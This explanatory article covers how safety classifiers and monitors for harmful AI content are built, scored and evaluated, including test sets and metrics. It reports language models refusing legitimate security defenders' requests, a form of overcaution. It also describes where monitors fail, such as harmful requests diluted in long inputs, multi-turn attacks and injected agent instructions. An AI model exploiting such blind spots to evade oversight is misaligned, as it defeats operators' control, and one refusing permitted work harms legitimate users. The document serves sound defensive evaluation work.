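# Interpreting and combining the outputs of safety classifiers and monitors for harmful AI content

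## What safety classifiers and monitors do and what they output

Companies that run AI chatbots and assistants check users' prompts and the models' responses for harmful content, such as instructions for building weapons, help with breaking into computers or encouragement of self-harm. Software does most of the checking because there is far too much text for people to read. A safety classifier is a model trained to decide whether a piece of text contains something a policy forbids. A monitor is any automated component that scores AI traffic for harm, which includes safety classifiers and also general-purpose language models that are simply instructed in writing to look for it. A monitor may score the prompt, the response, or both together (an exchange).

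Developers use monitors alongside training that makes the main model itself decline harmful requests, because that training alone does not hold up well enough against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for working on monitors at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals alongside system-level classifiers and offline detection, which runs after the conversation.

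### One exchange through a service

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's safety classifier of that name, includes an example in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America. The model answers that the user should steal one from the zoo.

An input classifier scores the prompt before the main model replies. A question about buying a tiger breaks no rule in the paper's policy, so it passes. In current services, the input often includes much more than what the user typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for customers, explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, search results and files, so a user can trigger a flag with a document somebody else wrote.

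The main model then produces its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and an output classifier scores it. In the tiger exchange, the harmful content is in the response, where the advice to steal falls under the paper's category of criminal planning. No input classifier could have caught it, because the prompt contained nothing harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) lists more serious examples of the same failure: a conversation that escalates slowly, a role-play that drifts, and a harmless question about a pesticide's toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in.

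Most services show the response as the model writes it, so an output classifier that waits for the complete response may flag harmful content after the user has read it. Holding the response back until the check is complete prevents this but makes the service feel slow. The remaining option is to score the response during generation and stop it partway, which requires judging unfinished text. Lenin and colleagues point out that the opening words of an answer about making a compound could lead into a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure.

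A flag is a monitor's verdict that an item is harmful. It settles nothing about what the service does next, and services do quite different things:

- **Block.** The user gets no answer, or the answer stops. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract its models' internal reasoning in this way.
- **Reroute.** A weaker model answers in place of the stronger one. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Claude Opus 5 as risky offensive cybersecurity work, the older Opus 4.8 can take over, with a notice to the user.
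- **Escalate.** The flag sends the exchange to a more expensive monitor, an arrangement known as a cascade, and the user notices nothing unless that monitor flags it too.
- **Log for review.** The response runs to its end, and a person or another system examines it afterwards.

The reroute to a weaker model can happen mid-sentence. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers, describes a block during generation after which the text already on the screen stays and the weaker model continues from it. Counting refusals in a log can be misleading, according to the guide, because blocks by a classifier and refusals by the model itself are both labeled "refusal". A separate field names the classifier responsible, but it can be empty.

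Logging requires the service to keep the text. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) reports that users of Claude Fable 5 had to let their prompts and outputs be kept for 30 days, and that some professional testers withheld their proprietary prompts as a result.

Flags can also be wrong. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026) reports that a flag sent the question "What is protein?" to the weaker model in the week Anthropic launched Fable 5. Within days, the same question got a normal answer.

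### Kinds of monitor and what they cost

Monitors differ in the text they cover. An input classifier processes only the prompt, and an output classifier only the response. An exchange classifier processes the response together with its prompt, which helps when the response is unclear by itself. For example, "steal one" is vague unless the prompt shows that it refers to a tiger. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt when it arrives, then scores the response as it is generated, a batch of tokens at a time. This first version used about 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers because it applied a larger model to the responses.

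They differ, too, in how they are built, and here the costs spread over several orders of magnitude.

A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned as a safety classifier. Llama Guard, with 7 billion parameters, is the standard early example. It receives a list of forbidden categories in plain words, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's, and the conversation. Changing the wording of the instruction lets the same guard check either inputs or outputs. Running a second language model over all the traffic is expensive. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the service by about 25%. Smaller guards cost less to run. HaloGuard 2.0 has 0.8 billion parameters, and its developers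 report that it takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response when one H100 processor handles 64 responses at once.

A prompted language model needs no extra training. The operator gives a general-purpose model an instruction describing what to look for, followed by the text to check, and can change the policy by editing the instruction. This is also the expensive option. Kramár and colleagues estimate that the cost of serving each request could double if the monitor is about as capable as the model it monitors. Some products fall between prompted models and guard models with a built-in policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, is a guard model without a ready-made policy, so Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) had to supply one to test it in *TWGuard*.

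An activation probe avoids the second language model altogether. While the main model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. The main model has to compute them anyway, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues work out how little that is for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. They take it to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe on all the layers needs one multiplication and one addition per activation:

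2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

For comparison they take a small external classifier with 4 billion parameters, at roughly two operations per parameter:

2 × 4,000,000,000 = 8,000,000,000 operations per token.

The external classifier does about 21,000 times as much arithmetic as the probe. This is a theoretical estimate that leaves out the engineering needed to collect the activations, but the gap would still be large after substantial correction. Only someone who runs the main model can read its activations, so a company that rents a model through an ordinary text interface cannot put a probe on it. Model developers do have this access. Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in Gemini, OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic tested a probe-based system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

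### Where the score comes from

A score is the number a monitor gives an item, and a higher score means harm is more likely. An item is flagged if its score is above the threshold. Nearly everything an operator can adjust after training depends on having a score to compare with a threshold, and not every monitor outputs a score.

Guard models provide one slightly out of sight. A language model writes by computing a probability for every token that could come next and then picking one. Llama Guard's training fixes the format of its reply so that the first token is either "safe" or "unsafe", and Inan and colleagues take the score from the probability of that token. Chu and colleagues spell out the conversion. If the guard writes "unsafe" with probability *p*, the score is *p*; if it writes "safe" with probability *p*, the score is 1 − *p*. Suppose it writes "safe" with probability 0.70. The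 visible verdict is "safe" and the score is 0.30, so an operator who has set the threshold at 0.25 will flag the item all the same. Going by the visible word alone amounts to using the same score with the threshold stuck at one half. (Subtracting from 1 assumes that the two words share all the probability between them, which should be nearly true of a model trained to that format.)

Probes produce a logit. For a single token, the simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the products and adds a constant:

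*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

With only three activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 1.2, 0.4 and −2, and a constant of −0.5, the sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. That sum, *z*, is the logit. It can be any number, positive or negative, and a standard formula, the sigmoid, turns it into a value between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A logit of 0 becomes a *p* of 0.50, a logit of 0.5 becomes 0.62, 2 becomes 0.88 and −3 becomes 0.05. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). A larger logit always gives a larger *p*, so a threshold of 2 on the logit flags the same items as a threshold of 0.88 on *p*, apart from rounding.

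A prompted model usually returns only a verdict. In the set-up of Kramár and colleagues, a program extracts a yes or a no from the model's reply, so there is no score to compare to a threshold. An operator who finds the monitor too lax cannot make it slightly stricter and has to rewrite the instruction or change the model. Rewriting may not help much, since Kramár and colleagues tried eight other instructions and saw no significant improvement. Operators who can see the model's token probabilities can get a score from those. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues appended a question about harm to the text and measured the probability the model gave to the harmful answer, which makes the prompted model behave like a guard model.

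The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a compromise between a verdict and a score. One version of the guard labels content safe, controversial or unsafe, and operators choose how strict to be by either flagging "controversial" content or letting it pass.

Monitors that run while a response is being generated output a score for every token, so a 500-token answer produces 500 scores. Monitors differ in what these scores refer to. HaloGuard's score is the probability that the response *so far* is unsafe. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the main model's own token probabilities to estimate how likely the *rest* of the response is to become unsafe. A score of 0.3 therefore refers to different text in each monitor. Operators also have to check against data whether scores are calibrated (for example, whether about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are harmful),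 because a value between 0 and 1 is not automatically a reliable probability.

### Four outcomes and a running example

With a threshold or a bare verdict, every item is either flagged or not flagged. Each item is also either harmful or harmless under the service's policy, so there are four possible outcomes. A harmful item is a true positive if the monitor flags it and a false negative if it doesn't. A harmless item is a false positive if the monitor flags it, as with the question about protein, and a true negative if it doesn't.

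Three rates summarise these counts, and each has a different denominator:

- **Recall** is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags: true positives divided by all harmful items.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it flags: false positives divided by all harmless items.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are harmful: true positives divided by all flags.

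Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of false positives. Precision is the fraction of flagged items that are harmful, while the false positive rate is the fraction of harmless items that are flagged.

A hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. It can choose between two monitors, each with a recall of 90%, so either would flag 90 of the harmful exchanges. Monitor A is cheap to run and has a false positive rate of 5%, so it would also flag 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Monitor B is expensive to run and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it would flag about 1,000 of them.

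| Outcome per day | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---:|---:|
| True positives (harmful, flagged) | 90 | 90 |
| False negatives (harmful, not flagged) | 10 | 10 |
| False positives (harmless, flagged) | 49,995 | about 1,000 |
| True negatives (harmless, not flagged) | 949,905 | about 998,900 |

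## Defining harmful content and building the test sets

The counts for monitors A and B depend on knowing which 100 of the day's 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful. In practice, a person, or a model standing in for one, has to decide this by applying a written policy to each exchange. If the policy changes, some exchanges labeled harmful become harmless, or the reverse. Every error rate then changes too, even though the monitor flags the same exchanges as before.

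### A written policy with four categories

Anthropic has published a policy for the cybersecurity classifiers that run alongside Claude Fable 5. The policy sorts requests into four categories, from most clearly dangerous to most clearly harmless.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software, moving stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
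| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system in order to assess it), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block, until Anthropic can restrict access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
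| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

A request's category depends on more than its wording. The policy prohibits techniques for evading antivirus software because they can do great harm and turn up often in real attacks, though Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use them too. It treats reverse engineering malware as benign but prohibits debugging it, even though both requests could come with the same file attached. The policy does not cover cheating in games, solving captchas or fraud that involves no malware, though separate classifiers cover some of these. A cyber classifier that lets an ordinary scam through has therefore not made an error.

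One of the boundaries between categories can also shift without any change to the policy. Finding a vulnerability is high-risk if other widely available models can't easily do it and low-risk if they can, so a request can move from high-risk to low-risk because a competitor released a better model. A label that was correct in spring may be wrong by autumn. Whoever maintains the test set needs to record the policy version and the date beside each label, and to recheck the items near this boundary.

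A hypothetical test set shows how much depends on where the line runs. It holds 1,000 cybersecurity requests, and a classifier flags 95 of the 100 prohibited ones, 120 of the 150 high-risk ones, 100 of the 250 low-risk ones and 10 of the 500 benign ones. That makes 325 flags. The error rates depend on which categories count as harmful:

| Categories that count as harmful | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
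|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prohibited only | 95.0% | 25.6% | 29.2% |
| Prohibited and high-risk | 86.0% | 14.7% | 66.2% |
| Prohibited, high-risk and low-risk | 63.0% | 2.0% | 96.9% |

All three rows describe the same 325 flags. A flag on a request to test a company's network for weaknesses counts as a false alarm in the first row and a correct detection in the other two. A penetration tester with a signed contract and the company running the service could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether that flag was correct.

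The second row comes closest to Anthropic's intentions, but it counts the 100 flags on low-risk requests as false positives, and many of those would be deliberate. The simplest remedy is to publish the flag rate for each category separately (95%, 80%, 40% and 2% in the example) and let readers decide which categories count as harmful under their own policy.

### Labels and disagreement

Two careful people can apply the same policy to the same request and choose different labels. One of them may have made a mistake, or the policy may be vague on that point, which rewriting it can fix. With dual-use requests, they may also disagree because they lack context, which rewriting the policy can't fix. Anthropic distinguishes legitimate high-risk work from harmful work by who is doing it and with what authorisation, and a labeller who sees only the text usually knows neither.

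Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, isolated this sort of missing context in a test of monitors for AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or banking software. Ray made two versions of each of 123 tool calls, with byte-identical actions and instructions. In one version the instruction came from the user, who had the authority to give it, and in the other it came from text returned by a tool, which had no authority. A monitor given only the action could do no better than chance. When monitors were given the source, a model with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorised version higher in 116 of the 123 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in only 15 and gave both versions the same score in the other 108. A test set for agents therefore has to record where each instruction came from, because otherwise the label depends on a fact that the monitor never receives.

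The usual measure of agreement between two labellers is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two labellers each call half the items harmful, they would agree on about 50% of all items by chance. If they agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

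*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) converts seven older benchmarks into one that asks only whether to flag an item. To check its labels, Hu had two models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel 150 items without seeing the existing labels. Both agreed well with those labels overall, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.87. On the 25 items from one source benchmark, Aegis, kappa fell to 0.68 and 0.61, or roughly four or five disagreements for each model. Yet the kappa between the two models on the same items was 0.91.

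A few of the Aegis labels are probably wrong, but the two models could also share a reading of the policy that the Aegis team did not, and 25 items are too few to tell. Ray similarly found that models from seven companies agreed more with one another than with the labels of an agent benchmark, but drew no conclusion about the cause without several human labellers to compare. An audit by models cannot replace that comparison because it does not show how often trained human reviewers differ.

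Wrong labels limit the accuracy that anyone can measure. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect monitor scores 95%, and a monitor that scores 97% must have reproduced some of the mistakes.

Wrong labels distort small error rates more than large ones. Suppose monitor B, with its true false positive rate of 0.1% and recall of 90%, runs on 10,000 items labelled harmless, 20 of which are really harmful. It flags about 10 of the 9,980 harmless items and 18 of the 20 harmful ones. The evaluator counts 28 false positives and reports a rate of 0.28%, nearly three times the true figure, because two labels in a thousand were wrong. A person can reread 28 items in an hour or so, and should. They should also reread the apparent misses, or the corrections will improve the monitor's measured false positive rate but leave any labelling errors in its miss rate.

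Another way to get cleaner labels is to discard the items people find difficult. ToxiGen, one of the seven sources in Safety-Flag, has human toxicity ratings from 1 to 5. Hu treats ratings of 4 and 5 as harmful and 1 and 2 as harmless, and leaves out the 3s. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it removes the borderline items on which a deployed monitor is most likely to make mistakes. Expert labels can also be wrong. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity specialists label the short attacks and hard negatives in their probe experiments, and still suspect that label errors explain some of the poor results.

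### The test sets an evaluation needs

With everything in one pile, the error rate mostly reflects the proportions of the mix. A sound evaluation keeps at least seven kinds of item apart:

- clear harm, which any reader of the policy would label the same way
- hard negatives, harmless items that look like harmful ones, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened
- ordinary traffic, sampled from what users really send
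- long inputs, with a harmful request somewhere inside a mass of documents or code
- conversations of several turns, in which the harm emerges gradually
- the other languages that users of the service write in
- attacks that the developers kept out of training

Ordinary traffic and hard negatives are both used to measure false alarms, but they produce very different rates. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to look for cyberattacks, flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts, 14.1% of short harmless questions about security, and 19.7% of harmless conversations about security. Any of these figures could appear in a product description as "the false positive rate".

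An operator needs both because hard negatives can cause far more than their share of false alarms. Suppose 1% of the 999,900 harmless exchanges in the running example resemble the short security questions, and the rest resemble ordinary prompts. A monitor with those rates would wrongly flag about 1,410 of the security-like exchanges and 2,970 of the ordinary ones. About a third of the false alarms would therefore come from that 1%, and they would mostly affect people who work in security.

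Hard negatives are most convincing when they come from real work. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes 2,390 interactions that Scale Labs analysed from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, yet the language models the students were using refused outright in 12.2% of the conversations, or about 290. This figure does not estimate any classifier's false positive rate, because the refusals came from the language models themselves and not from a separate classifier.

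The study does show how refusals varied with the request. Models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system, 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment and none about log analysis, which uses few words that sound like an attack. Refusal was 2.72 times as likely when the prompt contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". Mentioning authorisation also made refusal more likely. When the researchers rewrote prompts to remove such statements, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. A test set could include each request with and without a claim of authorisation, especially since an attacker can make the same claim.

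Even here, what counts as an error depends on the policy. Campbell treats all the refusals as failures because all the users were legitimate. Under Anthropic's categories, refusing to help take malware apart would be a mistake, but refusing to help develop an exploit would be intended, no matter who asked.

Test sets in other languages are the easiest to forget. Safety-Flag is entirely in English, and none of the nine data sets in the Gemini probe experiments is defined by language. Translating an English set is an easy way to start, but slang and slurs often have no direct equivalent, so native speakers should write some of the items.

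### How Google split its data, and what long inputs revealed

A developer uses training data to fit the monitor and validation data to choose among versions and set the threshold. The test data should play no part in either, since a monitor nearly always looks better on data that helped to shape it. The scheme that Kramár and colleagues used for cyber probes is a good model, partly because it shows which kinds of data they deliberately withheld:

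| Data set | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| **Harmless** | | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Short hard negatives | yes | no | yes |
| Hard negatives of several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Long ordinary prompts | no | no | yes |
| **Harmful** | | | |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks of several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Long attacks | no | no | yes |
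| Existing jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Automated red-teaming | no | no | yes |

No prompt appears in more than one split. The ordinary training prompts include random traffic from one Google service, while the validation and test traffic comes from another. The team used only non-coding ordinary prompts for validation and only coding ones for the test. The test therefore measures performance under distribution shift, a difference between the data a monitor was built on and the data it is used on. An operator should expect such a difference from the first day of service.

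In the automated red-teaming set, a program rewrote the short attacks. Rewriting can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, which would still be labeled harmful and count unfairly as a miss. A second program checked that the response to each rewritten prompt was harmful.

For the long inputs, the team surrounded short requests with the contents of public code repositories. The long ordinary prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, whereas the short attacks have fewer than 10,000. In the long attacks the harmful request comes at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Several of the probes that had trained only on short inputs did very badly on these long prompts, though one that scores a moving window of text held up well:

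| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, long inputs added to training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe over a moving window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
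| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging explains the first row. The linear probe computes a value for each token and takes the mean. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request gets +10 and every other token gets −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the mean is 4.5, well above a threshold of 0. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens it has learned to treat as important, but the weights must add up to one, so hundreds of thousands of other tokens can together take up most of the total.

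Using only the highest value avoids the dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are treated as independent, a 900-token prompt has about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has about a 59% chance. The probe that caught every long attack also flagged 82.1% of long harmless prompts, so its perfect recall is of very little use.

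Some of these errors may come from the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set using validation data that contained only short prompts. The attention probe misses nearly all the long attacks and flags no long ordinary prompts, as would happen if length lowered all its scores. In that case, a lower threshold for long inputs might catch some of the missed attacks. But the probe's scores may instead no longer separate long attacks from long ordinary prompts, and error rates at a single threshold can't distinguish between these explanations.

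Training on long inputs worked, but it took 22 times the computing resources, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the processors' memory. The moving-window probe performed nearly as well without any long training data, by looking for a short stretch of text that scores highly. Without the two long test sets, the team would have seen an attention probe that missed about 10% of attacks, and would have had no obvious reason to investigate further.

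Multi-turn conversations remained difficult even though the training data included similar ones. The moving-window probe missed 26.3% of the multi-turn attacks and flagged 11.5% of the harmless conversations. The second figure is imprecise. All the reported rates for the harmless set are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that it holds only 61 conversations, so a single one would change the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

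### The same guards on different data

Safety-Flag lets researchers compare guard models on the same items. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, half harmful and half harmless, so that a model couldn't score well by flagging everything. The benchmarks include prompt-response pairs, jailbreak-style prompts, offensive dialogue, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Four guard models, all released in 2024, were run on six of the seven. The seventh, Ethics, tests whether a model can tell if an action is immoral, which content-safety guards were not designed to do.

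| Monitor | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% |
| Six general-purpose models, average | 18.2% | 32.9% |

ShieldGemma scores poorly here partly because its policy covers only four types of harm, while BeaverTails, one of the benchmarks, has fourteen. Many of its misses are items it was never built to flag, but they still matter to an operator whose policy includes the other ten types. WildGuard and Aegis had the fewest misses, but both had the advantage of training on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names. All four guards are from 2024, so the ranking may not hold for newer ones such as Qwen3Guard or HaloGuard 2.0.

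The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. OLMo-2-7B, one of the general-purpose models, missed 94% of the harmful items from BeaverTails but 16% of those from XSTest, a set built around harmless prompts that sound unsafe. It let through a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B made the opposite mistake, flagging a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents.

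The layout of the question can change a prompted model's error rates. Models in Safety-Flag answer (A) to flag an item and (B) to let it pass. When Hu swapped the two letters and kept the items and policy the same, OLMo-2-7B went from missing 80% of the harmful items in Ethics to missing 2%, while its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. An operator who compares two prompted monitors has to keep the wording and order of the options fixed, and should probably try both orders.

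Llama Guard 3 turns up in three separate studies, which gives some idea of how far one family of guards can range:

| Test set | Version | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Six benchmarks in Safety-Flag (Hu) | 8B | 65.5% | 4.8% |
| Tool calls written for the study (Ray) | 8B | 85% | 9% |
| Injected agent instructions (Ray) | 8B | 54% | 10% |
| Medical questions (Li and colleagues) | 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% |

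Ray used two small test sets. The first has 60 tool calls, some of which break rules such as never emailing personal data to an unapproved recipient. The second has 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 injected instructions, which are commands that an attacker plants in material an agent will read. Llama Guard caught 19 of the 35, and with so few instructions, each one changes the detection rate by almost three percentage points. The drop from 85% to 54% still has a plausible explanation. An injected instruction to send money to an account is harmful because the user never asked for it, but its text is not offensive or dangerous. The monitors in this test received only the instruction, with no sign of where it came from, so a guard trained to recognise harmful content had little evidence of harm.

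The medical questions come from *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which includes 1,100 harmful questions in ten categories, such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. Language models produced rough drafts, which reviewers with medical backgrounds then rewrote or discarded. The small Llama Guard flagged nearly all of the final set. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service that developers call to check text, blocked only 46.0% of it. But the endpoint also blocked just 0.2% of harmless questions, while the three open guards blocked between 3.8% and 7.4%. The paper reports each monitor at only one setting, so it's unclear how much of the gap a stricter threshold would close.

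The 46.0% covers all the questions, of which about 40% pose as professional or forensic enquiries and the rest are direct or use role-play, so it doesn't measure disguised harm alone. Li and colleagues report recall of 97.5% for Granite Guardian and 98.5% for ShieldGemma, but the counts printed beside those percentages, 1,063 and 1,044 out of 1,100, give 96.6% and 94.9%. Even the lower figure for ShieldGemma is far above the 49.8% that a larger version scored on Safety-Flag.

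The harmless half of the medical test may also have made the test too easy for the guards. Li and colleagues took its 1,000 questions from a collection based on the American medical licensing exam. Exam questions have a recognisable style, so a guard could separate the two halves partly by how they are written. Kramár and colleagues reduced that risk by building their harmful and harmless long prompts in much the same way, with similar code around both, so that the request itself was the main difference.

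## Measuring missed harm and false alarms

Once a test set has labels, the four outcomes are easy to count but harder to condense into one number for comparing monitors. When harm is rare, the usual summaries can rank a worse monitor above a better one.

### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of all items that a monitor gets right. In the running example, only 100 of the day's 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, so a monitor that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99.99%. This is higher than monitor B's 99.90% and monitor A's 95.00%, even though that monitor misses every harmful exchange.

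A test set that is half harmful prevents this, but accuracy still counts misses and false alarms together. In Hu's benchmark, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1 mini have similar accuracy, at 82.7% and 84.7%, but they make different errors. Gemma flagged 27.2% of the harmless items and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4.1 mini flagged 5.7% and missed 24.9%.

F1 combines precision and recall, and leaves out the true negatives that inflate accuracy:

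F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and depends heavily on how much of the test set is harmful. On a set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, monitor A would score 0.92 and monitor B 0.95. With the same error rates on the service's real traffic, A would score 0.004 and B 0.15. The balanced test set makes the monitors look nearly equal, although A produces fifty times as many false alarms as B.

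### The ROC curve and its area

Accuracy and F1 describe a monitor at a single threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. Random scores give an area of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

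Two invented monitors, C and D, show how the area can mislead. The table applies them to the same day of traffic.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Harmful exchanges caught by C | Harmful exchanges caught by D |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 20 | 70 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 60 | 75 |
| 5% | about 50,000 | 90 | 80 |
| 20% | about 200,000 | 99 | 87 |

With straight lines between these points, C has an area of 0.97 and D has 0.91. But a service that can tolerate only 1,000 false alarms a day would catch 20 harmful exchanges with C and 70 with D. C is better only at thresholds that the service could not use. The area gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, so going from no recall to perfect recall at all rates below 0.1% would add at most 0.001 to it.

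Real detectors can also have a larger ROC area yet catch fewer attacks at a low false positive rate. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, on four open chat models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. They also tested a simple baseline, perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. On Llama-2, perplexity had an average ROC area of 0.57, hardly better than chance, while MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, had 0.94. But with thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, perplexity caught 17.1% of the attacks, averaged over the families, and MTK caught 12.5%.

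A change that improves a classifier's accuracy can also reduce its recall at the low false positive rates that matter. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier and ran it with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning raised accuracy but cut recall from 40.0% to 13.8% at a 1% false positive rate. At its default threshold, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of harmful items but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones.

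The drop occurred because reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, even when the classification was wrong. In one example, the estimated probability that a harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning continued. When false alarms have scores as high as correct detections, raising the threshold removes correct detections along with the false alarms.

### Precision-recall curves

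A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at each threshold. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) recommend it when harmless items greatly outnumber harmful ones, because readers of an ROC plot tend to misjudge what a small false positive rate means. Monitor A's 5% false positive rate puts it near the ideal top-left corner of an ROC plot, but it produces 49,995 false alarms a day.

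The area under this curve can unduly favour improvements in groups where positives are more frequent, as McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. For a safety monitor, that could mean rewarding progress on a common harm such as harassment over progress on a rare one such as help with biological weapons. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues also dispute the common claim that the area under this curve is generally the better measure for rare events.

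Precision also depends on the base rate, so the precision-recall area changes with the share of harmful examples in the test set. On a test set that is half harmful, monitor C has the larger area, 0.97 against 0.94 for D. At the service's base rate of 1 in 10,000, D has the larger area, about 0.047 against about 0.008 for C. An evaluator who switched from ROC to precision-recall but kept the balanced test set would still choose the wrong monitor.

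### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

It is safer to choose an acceptable false alarm rate first and then measure recall at that rate. For a rate of 0.1%, the evaluator scores a large set of harmless exchanges resembling the service's traffic and sets the threshold at the score that only 0.1% of them exceed. Recall for each category of harm is the share of harmful items in that category that score above the threshold.

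*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a study of detectors for commands hidden in a model's input, reports recall at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, on the grounds that most real traffic is harmless. Even 1% would be high for the example service, since it would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day. The service would need a lower rate, so its recall would likely be lower than the published figures at 1%.

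Recall needs to be reported per category because an average may not match the recall in any of them. Perplexity's average recall on Llama-2 was 17.1%, but it caught every prompt in one family, SAA, and only about 10% on average in the other eleven. ROC area per family can't replace recall, because two families can have similar areas but very different recall at the same threshold. On the same model, MTK's ROC area was 0.942 for SAA and 0.936 for another family, PAIR, but with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 11.4% of the SAA prompts and 76.8% of the PAIR prompts.

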